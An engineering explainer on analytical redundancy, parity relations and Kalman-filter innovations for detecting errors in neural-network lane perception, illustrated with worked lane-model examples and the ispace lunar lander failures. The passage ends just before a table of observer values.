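# Analytical redundancy and residuals for checking learned perception against vehicle dynamics

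## What is a residual, and why compare a camera or lidar estimate with a model of the vehicle?

Fault detection is the part of control engineering that deals with noticing when a component of a running machine no longer behaves as intended. Since the 1970s, engineers have checked sensors by predicting a sensor's reading from the machine's other sensors and a mathematical model of how the machine moves, then subtracting the prediction from the actual reading. The difference, called a residual, stays near zero while everything works and moves away from zero under faults that the method can detect. Monitoring software raises an alarm when the residual grows past a preset limit, called the alarm threshold.

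Automated cars, drones and spacecraft now depend on neural networks that turn camera images or a lidar's laser distance scans into positions and angles. Such a network can give a badly wrong position while all the hardware and software runs normally, and often nothing in its output indicates the error. Knowledge of how the vehicle can move provides an independent check. A 1.5-tonne car cannot move half a metre sideways in a tenth of a second, so if the position from the camera jumps by that much, a measurement is wrong.

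### State, input and output

Models for this purpose usually take what engineers call state-space form. The state is a list of numbers that sums up everything in the system's past that matters for its future; for a swinging pendulum, the angle and the speed are enough. Inputs are the known influences that push the state along, such as the torque of a motor. Outputs are what the sensors measure. With time divided into steps numbered k, a linear model reads

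x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k)

where x is the state, u the inputs and y the outputs. The matrix A determines how the state would develop if left alone, and B how the inputs change it. C picks out the parts or mixtures of the state that the sensors respond to. D covers inputs that reach a sensor directly, and is often zero.

Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, a survey of the field, add three unmeasured signals to both equations: the fault itself, natural disturbances such as wind, and noise. They then require two things of a residual. Leaving noise aside, it must be zero when there is no fault, whatever the inputs and disturbances happen to be, and it must respond when there is one. Their simplest example is a system whose output y and the output's rate of change always add up to the input u. The residual is then

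r = dy/dt + y − u

and anyone with a record of u and y can compute it. Suppose the sensor reads half a unit too high throughout. The rate of change still comes out right, y is half a unit too large, and the residual sits at 0.5.

### Duplicate sensors and analytical redundancy

The simplest way to check a sensor is to install another one. If two gyroscopes disagree, one of them is faulty, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to identify which. With three, software can discard the reading that disagrees with the other two. This is called hardware redundancy, and Sheikhi and colleagues note that it is a common recommendation for safety-critical systems. The extra sensors add weight, use power and cost money, and they protect only against faults that affect the units separately.

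Analytical redundancy replaces a duplicate sensor with a calculation. A model of the vehicle relates the measurements to one another, so a gyroscope can help check a camera even though the two measure different things. Engineers on NASA's F-8 fly-by-wire aircraft programme tried the idea in the 1970s. The check can be no better than the model, because an error in the model also produces a residual. Engineers call that part of a residual "model mismatch".

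For learned perception, avoiding shared mistakes is a stronger reason than cost to use a calculation instead of a duplicate sensor. Two identical cameras feeding two copies of the same network will look into the same fog and tend to make the same mistake, and comparing their outputs will then not reveal it. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, add that a fault early in a perception system propagates through the later stages, so extra sensors alone may not be enough. Gyroscopes and wheel-speed sensors do not depend on light, road paint or weather in the way a camera does, so although they have faults too, they seldom have the same ones as a camera at the same time.

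### The lane model

A car following its lane gives a model small enough to work through by hand. It has two equations:

d(k+1) = d(k) + T v θ(k)

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + T(ω(k) − v κ(k))

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| d | Lane offset: distance of the car to the left of the lane centre, in metres | Neural network working on camera images |
| θ | Heading error: angle by which the car points to the left of the lane's direction, in radians | The same network |
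| ω | Yaw rate: how fast the car turns to the left, in radians per second | Gyroscope |
| v | Speed, in metres per second | Wheel-speed sensors |
| κ | Curvature of the road: one divided by the radius of the bend, positive to the left | Map, or the same camera |
| T | Length of a time step, in seconds | Computer clock |

In the equation for d, a car that points slightly to the left drifts to the left. Its sideways speed is v times the sine of θ, and for small angles the sine is almost equal to the angle. At 0.1 radians, or nearly six degrees, they differ by less than 0.2 per cent. The equation for θ compares the car's turning rate, which the gyroscope measures, with the rate at which the direction of the lane ahead turns, which is v times κ. If the two rates match, the car follows the bend and its heading error stays constant.

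In state-space terms, the state is the pair (d, θ), the inputs are ω and κ, and C is the identity matrix because the network estimates both state variables. The model assumes that the car travels exactly where it points, although tyres slip a little sideways in a bend, and that speed is constant within each step. These simplifications cause model mismatch, which is small in gentle driving.

A plain residual follows by moving everything in the offset equation to one side and putting in the network's estimates, which carry a hat:

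r(k+1) = d̂(k+1) − d̂(k) − T v θ̂(k)

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour) and the time step is 0.1 seconds. The network estimates that the car is 0.20 metres left of centre with a heading error of 0.01 radians. In one step the car should drift 0.1 × 25 × 0.01 = 0.025 metres further left, to an offset of 0.225 metres. If the network then misidentifies a strip of repair tar as the lane line and outputs an offset of 0.60 metres, the residual is 0.60 − 0.225 = 0.375 metres. This is easy to detect if the estimates ordinarily scatter by two or three centimetres.

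The heading equation yields a residual in the same way, and this one brings in the gyroscope:

r(k+1) = θ̂(k+1) − θ̂(k) − T(ω(k) − v κ(k))

The check is less independent if the model's curvature comes from the camera being tested, and it can then miss errors. Suppose the car drives straight along a motorway while the network tracks the markings of an exit that bends left with a radius of 500 metres, a curvature of 0.002 per metre. Relative to those markings, the car's heading changes by −0.005 radians in every step. If the map supplies the curvature, which is zero for the straight road, the model predicts no change and the residual is −0.005. If the camera supplies it, the network will probably output the curvature of the exit as well, so the model predicts the same heading change that the network found and the residual is zero.

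The model uses the yaw rate and speed as if they were known exactly. Gyroscope drift therefore disturbs the heading residual just as a network error does, and telling the two apart requires fault isolation.

### A neural network as a sensor

These equations work the same way whether or not a network produced d̂ and θ̂. Both are numbers with units that arrive at regular intervals and refer to quantities in the vehicle's state. Checking them requires no access to the network's weights or training data, and the check still works after a supplier replaces the network.

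Han and colleagues put this in a formula. They write the output of a perception system as

y = h(z(x, e)) + ν

where z is what the camera or lidar records, h is the processing that turns the recording into an estimate, and ν is noise. The recording depends on the state x of the vehicle and also on e, the unmeasured condition of the surroundings: lighting, weather, moving objects. In the lane example h is the network, and e would include low sun, worn paint and a lorry that hides the line.

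The formula also shows how a learned estimate differs from an ordinary sensor reading. Engineers can usually describe a gyroscope's output as the true yaw rate plus a small error whose behavior they have measured on a test bench. A learned estimate is also, by definition, the true value plus a perception error. But that error depends on e, which includes conditions such as low sun and worn paint that a model of the vehicle's motion does not describe. Treating the network as a sensor is therefore a sound way to compute a residual, but it is harder to predict how large that residual will be on an ordinary day with no fault.

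### What counts as a fault

"Fault" has a wider meaning for perception than for a gyroscope, where it nearly always means that something has broken or drifted. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. Its examples include damaged lenses, dead pixels, failing laser diodes, scattering by rain and fog, and sensors whose clocks are no longer synchronized. A neural network can also compute correctly and still give a wrong answer because the input is unlike its training data, and this is the error that concerns its users most. Han and colleagues class it as an algorithmic error and aim to diagnose it as well as physical malfunctions.

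The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from a function that works as built but is insufficient for the situation. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262 and environmental ones under ISO 21448. They call all of these "faults" because they all corrupt the output. This broad usage suits residuals, which respond to the size and timing of an error but do not identify its cause.

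The lane model gives an idea of how differently these faults can appear:

- A knock turns the camera by one degree, so that every heading estimate is 0.0175 radians too high. The car drives straight down the middle of its lane, yet the model predicts a drift of 4.4 centimetres in each step. The drift never comes, and the offset residual stays at −4.4 centimetres.
- Images reach the network 0.2 seconds late. Offset and heading are equally out of date, so they still agree with each other and the offset residual shows almost nothing. The gyroscope is on time, though. If the driver begins a lane change on a straight road and the yaw rate rises from zero to 0.05 radians per second within those 0.2 seconds, the heading residual reaches −0.005 radians.
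- The network meets a road surface it has never seen and takes a seam for a line. No component has failed, and the residual may look just like the one from a damaged lens.

### A range sensor that answered too late

The loss of a lunar lander in June 2025 shows the risk of having only one good source for a quantity a vehicle needs. The sensor was a laser range finder, which measures distance using reflected light, and no neural network was involved.

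The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Resilience spacecraft on the Moon on 6 June 2025, during Hakuto-R Mission 2. In its cause analysis, ispace (2025) reported that the craft was nearly upright in the final phase, that its laser range finder began giving valid measurements late, and that the lander could not slow down enough. The range finder was designed to measure altitude from about two miles up but gave no reading until the craft was less than half a mile up, according to *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* (Sookdeo, 2025). Company officials said the lander was still descending at 42 metres per second when contact ended, and that it crashed five seconds later (*Japanese Company Blames Laser Tool for 2nd Crash Landing On the Moon*, MBT Magazine, 2025).

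ispace put the cause in the hardware of the range finder and cleared the guidance software, the propulsion and the power supply. It went further only by elimination. Having found no mounting error and no abnormal attitude, it judged it likely that the range finder had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. It did not settle why. The candidates listed in the Space.com article *Private Japanese moon lander crashed due to laser errors, ispace says* include the reflectivity of the ground, the angle and power of the laser, the speed of the craft and radiation. Han and colleagues cite the landing as a case of "erroneous altitude values", which is more than the company's analysis supports. That analysis describes valid values that arrived too late.

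A panel of mostly outside experts later reviewed the design around the sensor. According to ispace's *External Review Task Force Report* (2026), the lander had two sources of altitude, the range finder and the inertial units, which measure acceleration and rotation so that a computer can add up the craft's movement. Errors accumulate in this process, so an error of one metre per second in vertical speed becomes 600 metres of altitude after ten minutes. The panel therefore described the inertial altitude as very uncertain and the range finder as the only accurate source. There were two range finders, but the fault-detection requirements covered the failure of a single unit of each sensor type, not the failure of both range finders. The software also had no alternative plan for poor range-finder performance, a risk the project had identified beforehand.

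Duplicates gave little protection against a weakness they could share. Analytical redundancy with the lander's existing equipment probably would not have saved it either, because for most of the descent there was no valid range measurement to compare with a prediction, and the inertial altitude was too rough to land by. The panel recommended adding navigation by terrain images as another source of altitude, provided the method does not start from an existing altitude estimate. The same need for independence applies to the curvature term in the lane model.

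The company's first attempt, in April 2023, failed because the software wrongly ignored data from a working sensor. As the lander crossed a crater rim about three kilometres high, the measured altitude rose sharply and no longer matched the altitude the software expected. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains that a filter designed to exclude data from a faulty sensor treated the large gap as a fault and rejected the range finder's data from then on. The software estimated that the lander had reached the ground when it was still about five kilometres up, and the lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel.

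## How does a parity relation test a learned position estimate, and which errors can it never see?

A parity relation is an equation that links measurements and known inputs over a short time window. It holds whatever state the vehicle was in when the window began, so the check doesn't need an estimate of that state. The filter on ispace's first lander, by contrast, depended on an altitude that the software itself had estimated. If the measurements violate the parity relation by more than noise and model mismatch can explain, there is a fault.

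Potter and Suman introduced parity relations in 1977 for groups of similar instruments that point in different directions. Acceleration has three components, so four accelerometers give one more reading than necessary, and some fixed weighted sum of the four readings must always be zero. Chow's MIT doctoral thesis, *Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (1980), calls this direct redundancy because it relates readings from the same moment, and uses the term temporal redundancy when the equations of motion relate readings from different moments. *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) covered both kinds in one theory, but its construction missed some relations in systems where a fault sets off internal motion that nothing else can excite. *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*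 (Nyberg, 1997) corrected this omission and worked out which faults a parity relation can reveal.

### Eliminating the unknown state

The derivation starts from the state-space model, with a fault f added to both equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + K f(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k) + L f(k)

The matrix K determines how the fault affects the state, and L determines how it affects the measurements. K is zero for an error in a network's output, because a wrong estimate does not move the car by itself. If the car steers by the wrong estimate, the gyroscope measures the resulting turn, and that measurement enters the calculation as a known input.

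Substituting the first equation into the second, again and again, expresses every later output through the state at the start of the window:

y(k) = C x(k) + D u(k) + L f(k)

y(k+1) = CA x(k) + CB u(k) + D u(k+1) + CK f(k) + L f(k+1)

y(k+2) = CA² x(k) + CAB u(k) + CB u(k+1) + D u(k+2) + CAK f(k) + CK f(k+1) + L f(k+2)

Now stack the outputs in one tall column Y, the inputs in a column U and the faults in a column F. The whole window becomes a single equation:

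Y = O x(k) + Q U + P F

O is the observability matrix, with rows C, CA, CA² and so on. Q and P contain the coefficients of the inputs and the faults, respectively. Y and U are recorded, so only the unknown state x(k) prevents a check.

To remove it, look for a row of weights w that turns the observability matrix into zeros:

w O = 0

Mathematicians call the set of all such rows the left null space of O. Multiplying the stacked equation by w makes the state drop out, and moving the inputs to the left gives the residual:

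r = w (Y − Q U) = w P F

A computer evaluates the left-hand expression from measurements. The right-hand expression contains only the fault, so r is zero when there is no fault, noise or model mismatch. The rows w that satisfy the condition make up the parity space, and each is a separate test.

Suitable weights exist whenever the window gives more equations than unknowns. With m outputs, s samples in the window and n state variables, there are sm equations for n unknowns, so *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) allows up to sm − n independent relations in one residual.

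### The lane offset on its own

Take a network that supplies only the lane offset d. The known input is ω − vκ, the car's yaw rate relative to the lane, and speed is constant over the window. Three consecutive offsets are then

d(k) = d(k)

d(k+1) = d(k) + T v θ(k)

d(k+2) = d(k) + 2 T v θ(k) + T² v (ω(k) − v κ(k))

The rows of the observability matrix are (1, 0), (1, Tv) and (1, 2Tv). The weights 1, −2 and 1 cancel both columns, since 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 and −2Tv + 2Tv = 0. Neither the true offset nor the true heading at the start of the window matters any more, and the residual is

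r(k+2) = d̂(k+2) − 2d̂(k+1) + d̂(k) − T² v (ω(k) − v κ(k))

Three equations with two unknowns leave one relation, so apart from scaling this is the only test that three offsets allow.

The weights are the coefficients of the lane model's characteristic equation, (λ − 1)² = λ² − 2λ + 1 = 0, the polynomial equation that gives the eigenvalues of the model's matrix. They work because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation. Chow uses the theorem to show that each sensor has such a relation on its own, which can serve as a self-test if the inputs are reliable. The thesis derives a formula for a general system with two state variables, and substituting the lane model's numbers gives the residual above.

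The residual compares a sideways acceleration derived from the camera with one that comes mostly from the gyroscope. Its first three terms measure how much the sideways movement changed from one frame to the next. The product v(ω − vκ) is the car's sideways acceleration relative to the lane, computed from the gyroscope, speed sensor and map, and multiplying by T² converts it into a change of position.

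### Errors that flash past and errors that leave nothing

Write the network's estimate as the true offset plus a perception error f. The true offset satisfies the relation, which leaves

r(k+2) = f(k+2) − 2f(k+1) + f(k)

Suppose the camera delivers 20 frames per second, so T is 0.05 seconds. A car drives straight, but the network's estimates run 0.20, 0.20, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 metres because it has switched to a strip of repair tar. The residuals are 0.40, −0.40 and 0 metres. Two frames (0.1 seconds) after the jump, the residual is back to zero, although the estimate is still 40 centimetres wrong.

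| Error in the offset estimate | Residual, frame by frame |
|---|---|
| One wrong frame, 40 cm | 40, −80, 40, then 0 cm |
| Jump of 40 cm that persists | 40, −40, then 0 cm |
| Drift that begins suddenly, 20 cm per second | 1, then 0 cm |
| Constant bias since before the window | 0 cm throughout |
| Error that accelerates at 1 metre per second squared | 0.125, then 0.25 cm in every frame |

The drift is the most troubling error in the table because the estimate is off by a metre after five seconds, and the only sign of it was a one-centimetre pulse in the residual when the drift began.

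Noise would hide that pulse. If each offset estimate scatters with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, independently from frame to frame, the weights 1, −2 and 1 multiply the variance by 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, so the standard deviation of the residual is √6 × 5 = 12.2 centimetres. A 40-centimetre jump is a little over three standard deviations and should usually be noticeable. The one-centimetre pulse would be undetectable, as would the accelerating error in any single frame.

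### At frame rate, a test of smoothness

The model enters this residual only through the term T²v(ω − vκ), which is tiny at frame rate. At 25 metres per second, with a relative yaw rate of 0.1 radians per second, the car accelerates sideways at 2.5 metres per second squared, which is a brisk manoeuvre. For T = 0.05 seconds, the term is still only 0.6 centimetres, a twentieth of the noise. Removing the gyroscope from the calculation would therefore make no practical difference. In practice, the residual only checks that the estimate is smooth, meaning that three successive offsets lie roughly on a straight line.

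Requiring the estimate to be smooth is a weak test. If the perception software freezes and repeats an offset of 0.20 metres while the driver begins that manoeuvre, the estimate is perfectly smooth, and the residual is −0.6 centimetres per frame. One second later, the car has moved about 1.2 metres sideways.

The same term grows with the square of the time step and reaches 62.5 centimetres at T = 0.5 seconds. The frozen estimate now produces a residual of −62.5 centimetres. That is about five standard deviations of the noise, so the gyroscope can test the camera over steps of this length.

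A test with a longer step can still use the gyroscope readings in between. In a window of 21 frames, the weights can be 1 for the first offset, −2 for the eleventh, 1 for the last and 0 for all others. The product Q U then gives the intermediate gyroscope readings weights that rise from 1 to 10 and fall back to 1. This relation, one of 19 independent relations for that window, also shows a jump for longer. A jump of 40 centimetres produces a residual of 40 centimetres for half a second and then −40 centimetres for another half second, compared with two frames in total for the three-frame test. The drift of 20 centimetres per second produces a hump that peaks at 10 centimetres. Both residuals still return to zero.

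Model errors also grow with the square of the step. A gyroscope that reads 0.005 radians per second too high contributes 0.03 centimetres at frame rate and 3 centimetres at half a second. If the map shows a straight road where the real one bends with a radius of 2,000 metres, the half-second residual is off by almost 8 centimetres. A designer has to pick a step long enough for the vehicle's motion to matter and short enough for the model to remain accurate.

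It helps to build a parity relation from equations that are hard to get wrong. In Chow's aircraft example, acceleration is by definition the rate of change of velocity, but the formula for the aerodynamic forces that cause it comes from measurements and can be rather inaccurate. The lane model needs no such force formula because it takes the yaw rate from a gyroscope. Many lane-keeping controllers instead use a "bicycle model", which merges the left and right wheels and predicts the car's turning from steering, mass and tyre stiffness. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses one whose state variables are offset, heading and the rate of change of each. A parity relation built on such a model can do without the gyroscope, but worn tyres or a wet road will then show up in the residual.

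### The set of healthy trajectories

We can see geometrically why constant and steadily growing errors disappear. If we subtract the input term from the offsets, we can treat three consecutive values as the coordinates of a point in space. A car at a constant offset in the lane gives three equal coordinates, so its point lies on the line through the origin along (1, 1, 1). Steady sideways drift adds a multiple of (0, 1, 2). Combinations of these two vectors fill a plane through the origin, and a car that obeys the lane model can only produce points on that plane.

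Sheikhi and colleagues call the general version of this plane the healthy behaviour set, which contains all records of inputs and outputs that the model allows when there is no fault. A fault is detectable if it takes the record outside the set. The weight vector (1, −2, 1) is perpendicular to the plane, and the residual divided by √6 is the distance of the measured point from the plane. *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) uses the same geometry to define the parity space as the set of directions perpendicular to the columns of the observability matrix. It also starts from this geometry to develop relations that hold approximately when the model is uncertain.

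A constant bias shifts the point along (1, 1, 1) and a steady drift shifts it along (0, 1, 2). Both directions lie in the plane, so the distance stays zero. An offset estimate that is always 30 centimetres too far left would be correct for a car 30 centimetres further left making the same movements, so no calculation with these measurements can distinguish the two cases.

For linear models, a parity relation misses an error exactly when the error by itself is a motion the model would allow with all known inputs at zero. Sheikhi and colleagues count deliberate manipulation among the possible faults, and a manipulation that meets this condition also goes undetected.

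### Detectable and strongly detectable

Control theorists distinguish errors that affect a residual only briefly from those with a lasting effect. Nyberg calls a fault detectable if it affects some residual at all, and strongly detectable if some residual settles at a nonzero value when the fault is constant. Chen and Patton defined both terms in 1994 as properties of a particular residual. Nyberg redefined them as properties of the system, which depend on whether any suitable residual exists.

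The stacked equation supplies the test. Let N be a matrix whose rows span the left null space of O. A fault is detectable if

N P ≠ 0

and, when the fault enters the measurements directly, as a perception error does, it is strongly detectable if

N P 1 ≠ 0

where 1 stands for a column of ones, that is, a fault with the same size in every sample. For the lane offset alone, P is the identity matrix and N is the row (1, −2, 1). The first product is not zero, so offset errors are detectable. The second is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so they are not strongly detectable.

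Nyberg also proved that a window of n + 1 samples, three for the lane model, is enough to settle both questions. If a constant offset bias leaves no lasting trace in three samples, a longer window will not reveal it, though it will help against noise. Switching to an observer, an algorithm that runs the model alongside the car, will not reveal it either, because every linear residual generator is based on a parity relation, as Nyberg and Nielsen note in a conference paper of the same title.

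Nyberg's condition settled an open question about a standard laboratory machine, a cart that balances an upright pendulum. Chen and Patton had found that their residual gave no lasting response to a constant fault in the first of the machine's three sensors, which measures the cart's position along its track, and they asked whether another design could do better. The condition shows that constant faults in the second and third sensors are strongly detectable, but that no design can give a lasting response to one in the first. Moving the whole apparatus half a metre along the track does not change how the pendulum swings, just as moving a car half a metre sideways does not change how it steers.

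In both machines the unprotected quantity is a sum of past movement that affects nothing else. Such sums, or integrations, are a common cause of weak detectability. But Nyberg's *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems* shows that an integration does not always weaken detectability, and gives an example without any integration in which the fault still leaves only a short pulse.

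### Adding the heading

The heading error in the lane model is such a harmless case. It is a sum of past turning, but it also drives the offset, so a constant heading bias is visible. When the network estimates heading as well, two consecutive frames supply four numbers for two unknowns, which leaves two relations. These are the plain offset and heading residuals from the lane model. The offset residual r₁ is the change in offset minus T v θ̂, the drift implied by the heading estimate. The heading residual r₂ is the change in heading minus T(ω − vκ), the car's turn relative to the lane.

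A constant heading bias β cancels in r₂ but leaves −Tvβ in r₁ for as long as it lasts. For the camera turned one degree by a knock, this is −2.2 centimetres in every frame at 20 frames per second. The noise of the two offsets alone has a standard deviation of √2 × 5 = 7.1 centimetres, so a single frame is too noisy to reveal the bias reliably. When the residuals are summed over one second, the bias contributes −44 centimetres, because the biased heading implies a sideways movement that the offset estimates do not show. All the offsets between the first and the last cancel in the sum, so their noise contribution is still 7.1 centimetres and the bias is strongly detectable in practice as well as in theory.

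A constant bias in the offset still cancels, because r₁ contains the offset only as a difference between frames and r₂ does not contain it. A bicycle model would not change this, because the car's position in the lane does not affect the rest of its motion in that model either.

The second output makes the steady drift detectable. If the offset estimate drifts by 20 centimetres per second while the heading estimate is correct, one centimetre remains in r₁ in every frame, which adds up in the same way. But both estimates come from one network and one image, so they can be wrong together. Suppose the car passes a motorway exit whose marking branches off in a straight line at an angle of 0.02 radians, and the network follows that marking. The heading estimate is then off by a constant 0.02 radians, and the offset estimate drifts by 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 metres per second, as it would for a car with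 that heading. The two wrong estimates together describe a possible motion and therefore lie in the healthy set, so both residuals are zero except for a single pulse of 0.02 radians in r₂ when the network switches lines. For a network that locks on to the wrong line, this seems a more natural failure than an error in one output alone.

Chow describes a way to keep a jump in one measurement visible in the residual for longer. In the example, a constant bias in an aircraft's velocity sensor appears in the ordinary residual for one step and then vanishes. If the computer instead starts from one velocity measurement and predicts later velocities by adding up accelerometer readings, the bias remains in the difference between measurement and prediction. For the lane, the computer would start from one offset estimate and add T v θ̂ at each step. A later jump of 40 centimetres in the estimate would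 then stay in the residual.

So would every other error. A heading bias of 0.001 radians, less than a tenth of a degree, builds up to 1.5 metres within a minute. Chow therefore recommends using the method for short periods or restarting it regularly, but each restart treats any bias present at that moment as correct. The method doesn't contradict Nyberg's result, which covers only stable residuals, where the effect of an error in the starting value gradually fades, because in this prediction that effect never fades.

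### When part of the motion is unmeasured

The inputs so far have been known, but side wind and tyre slip also move a car, and no sensor measures them. A useful residual must not respond to such unknown inputs. They add a term H V to the stacked equation, where V lists the unknown inputs and H contains their coefficients. The weights must then cancel H as well as O, so fewer sets of weights are possible.

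Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, gives the general condition. Let G_d describe how the unknown inputs affect the outputs, and G_f how the fault does. Leaving noise aside, a residual that ignores the unknown inputs and responds to the fault exists if and only if

rank [G_d G_f] > rank G_d

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has, so the fault must affect the measurements in a way that no combination of unknown inputs could reproduce. Varga adds that this usually holds when there are more measurements than unknown inputs.

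The lane model illustrates the condition and why it includes the word "usually". Suppose first that the road's curvature is unknown. If the offset is the only output, the model has one measurement and one unknown input. Both ranks are 1, and no test is possible, because any sequence of offsets could result from some bend in the road. Adding the heading gives a second measurement. The rank then rises to 2 for an error in either output, and r₁ can still be used as a residual because it does not contain the curvature.

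Suppose that the curvature is known but the car slips sideways at an unknown speed. There are again two measurements and one unknown input, yet offset errors are undetectable. Slip and offset errors both change only the offset, so the ranks are equal. Some offset errors become detectable if we assume that slip is limited. Varga allows designers to treat an unknown input that they cannot cancel as additional noise. At 25 metres per second, a car travelling at an angle of 0.01 radians to its heading moves 1.25 centimetres sideways per frame. Slip of that size could cause a drift of 25 centimetres per second indefinitely, but not a jump of 40 centimetres in one frame.

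Noise limits how small an error a residual can detect, even where the rank condition holds. Varga estimates the smallest detectable fault by dividing the largest possible noise by the "fault-to-noise gap", the ratio of the residual's sensitivity to faults to its sensitivity to noise. For the offset alone, this ratio is 1 whichever weights the designer chooses, because the network's noise and errors enter the equations at the same place. Only the shape of an error over time can distinguish it from noise. If the noise never exceeds 5 centimetres, it can push the three-frame residual to (1 + 2 + 1) × 5 = 20 centimetres, so a threshold of 20 centimetres avoids false alarms. A jump is certain to cross that threshold only if it exceeds 40 centimetres, because noise can offset up to 20 centimetres of it.

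### An absolute reference

To expose a constant offset bias, a designer has to add a measurement that depends on where the car is and not only on how it moves. One candidate is a satellite position combined with a precise map of the lanes. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) computes the sideways distance to the lane twice, once from camera images and once from the estimated position of the vehicle and a high-precision map. The system uses a classical lane-detection method and not a neural network, and its purpose is to detect false satellite positions with the camera's help. The comparison works equally well in the other direction:

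r(k) = d̂(k) − d_map(k)

This is direct redundancy, the case Potter and Suman started from. It needs no time window or equation of motion. A 30-centimetre bias shifts the residual by 30 centimetres for as long as the bias lasts, so the offset bias is now strongly detectable in Nyberg's terms. The straight exit marking now shows up in the residual too, because the camera's offset drifts from the map's by half a metre per second.

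The reference's error has to be much smaller than the bias in question. Ordinary satellite positioning, with errors of several metres, is not accurate enough. The reference also has to be independent of the camera. Some positioning software improves the satellite fix by matching the lane lines in the camera image to the map. A camera bias then shifts the reference position too, and part or all of the bias disappears from the residual.

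## How does an observer produce residuals, and why can the alarm fade while the fault remains?

An observer runs the vehicle model while the vehicle drives. In every time step it predicts the next measurement and uses part of the difference between measurement and prediction to correct its estimate of the state. This difference is called the innovation, and it can serve as a residual. A parity relation uses only the measurements within its window, whereas an observer's estimate depends on all earlier measurements. This averages out noise, but it also lets wrong measurements affect later predictions. After a while the observer may predict the faulty measurements closely, which makes the residual small even though the fault remains.

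### The Luenberger observer

The standard form is named after the control engineer David Luenberger. Let z be the observer's estimate of the state, as distinct from the network's estimates, which carry a hat. If no input reaches the sensors directly, the observer is

r(k) = y(k) − C z(k)

z(k+1) = A z(k) + B u(k) + G r(k)

The first line gives the innovation. The second is the vehicle model plus a correction, and the gain matrix G determines how strongly each innovation changes each part of the estimate. With G = 0, the observer is a plain simulation. Chen (1995), in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, notes that a simulation is simple but unreliable when the monitored system is unstable, because nothing stops the simulation and the system from drifting apart.

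Let e = x − z be the error of the observer's estimate. Subtracting the observer from the vehicle model removes the known inputs and leaves, when there is no fault,

e(k+1) = (A − G C) e(k)

The eigenvalues of A − GC, called the observer's poles, determine how quickly the error decays. A pole of 0.8 shrinks the error by a fifth each step. The error vanishes only if all poles are smaller than one in magnitude.

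A perception error f enters through the measurement. Using the fault matrix L from the parity relations, the equations become

e(k+1) = (A − G C) e(k) − G L f(k)

r(k) = C e(k) + L f(k)

The fault enters the residual directly, through the term L f. It also enters through the estimate, with the opposite sign, because the observer's correction pulls the estimate towards the faulty measurement. This second effect can grow until it cancels the first.

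### The Kalman filter and its innovation

Luenberger's equations leave the gain to the designer. A Kalman filter computes it from two assumptions about noise: how far the vehicle may stray from the model in one step, and how far the measurements may stray from the truth. Nyberg and Frisk (2020), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, give the calculation as a correction followed by a prediction. For a linear model the two combine into

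S = C P Cᵀ + R

G = A P Cᵀ S⁻¹

P(k+1) = A P Aᵀ − G S Gᵀ + Q

P, Q, R and S are covariance matrices. Their diagonal entries are variances, and their off-diagonal entries describe how the errors in two quantities vary together. The letters P and Q are standard here and are unrelated to the P and Q in the stacked parity equation.

| Matrix | What it stands for when a camera network supplies offset and heading |
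|---|---|
| A | The lane model: how offset and heading develop from one frame to the next |
| C | Which state variables the network estimates; the identity matrix if it estimates both |
| Q | Movement the model does not predict in one step, from tyre slip, gyroscope noise or map errors |
| P | Uncertainty of the observer's prediction before the new frame arrives |
| R | Assumed size of the network's perception error |
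| S | Expected scatter of the innovation, from the prediction and the network together |

R is an assumption made by the designer, usually based on drives in which a better instrument recorded the true position, and it holds only for conditions like those on the drives. Setting its off-diagonal entries to zero means assuming that the network's offset and heading errors are uncorrelated, although both come from the same image. The designer also assumes that the errors average zero and are independent from one moment to the next, as Gustafsson (2005) states in *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*.

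To judge whether an innovation is unusually large, software can compare it with S by computing the normalised innovation squared:

ε = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

For a single measurement, ε is r²/S, the squared innovation divided by its expected variance. With several measurements, weighting by S⁻¹ puts metres and radians on a common scale and accounts for correlated errors. If the assumptions are right, the average value of ε equals the number of measurements. If the errors are also Gaussian, ε follows a chi-square distribution, which designers can use to set an alarm threshold.

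Suppose a network's offset estimates scatter by 5 centimetres, so R is 0.0025 square metres. Suppose also that unmodelled slip moves the car sideways by about 1.1 centimetres per frame, so Q is 0.000125 square metres. With the heading known, the filter settles at a prediction uncertainty of 2.5 centimetres, an expected innovation of 5.6 centimetres and a gain of 0.2.

A wrong R can cause needless alarms or hide real errors. In low sun, the estimates might scatter by 15 centimetres while R is still set for 5. The average of ε then rises from 1 to about 8, and alarms become more frequent even though the network has no lasting error. A cautious designer might instead set R for 15 centimetres from the start. In ordinary weather, a sudden error of 30 centimetres would then give an ε of 3.7, compared with 29 under the original setting, and could easily be mistaken for noise.

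### A half-metre error that disappears in 0.3 seconds

The same filter shows how an observer absorbs a fault. It tracks only the offset, takes the heading as known and has a gain of 0.2. Frames arrive 20 times per second, and an alarm sounds when the innovation exceeds 0.15 metres. At some point the network switches to a strip of repair tar, and from then on every offset estimate is 0.5 metres too far left. Leaving noise aside, the observer produces these values:

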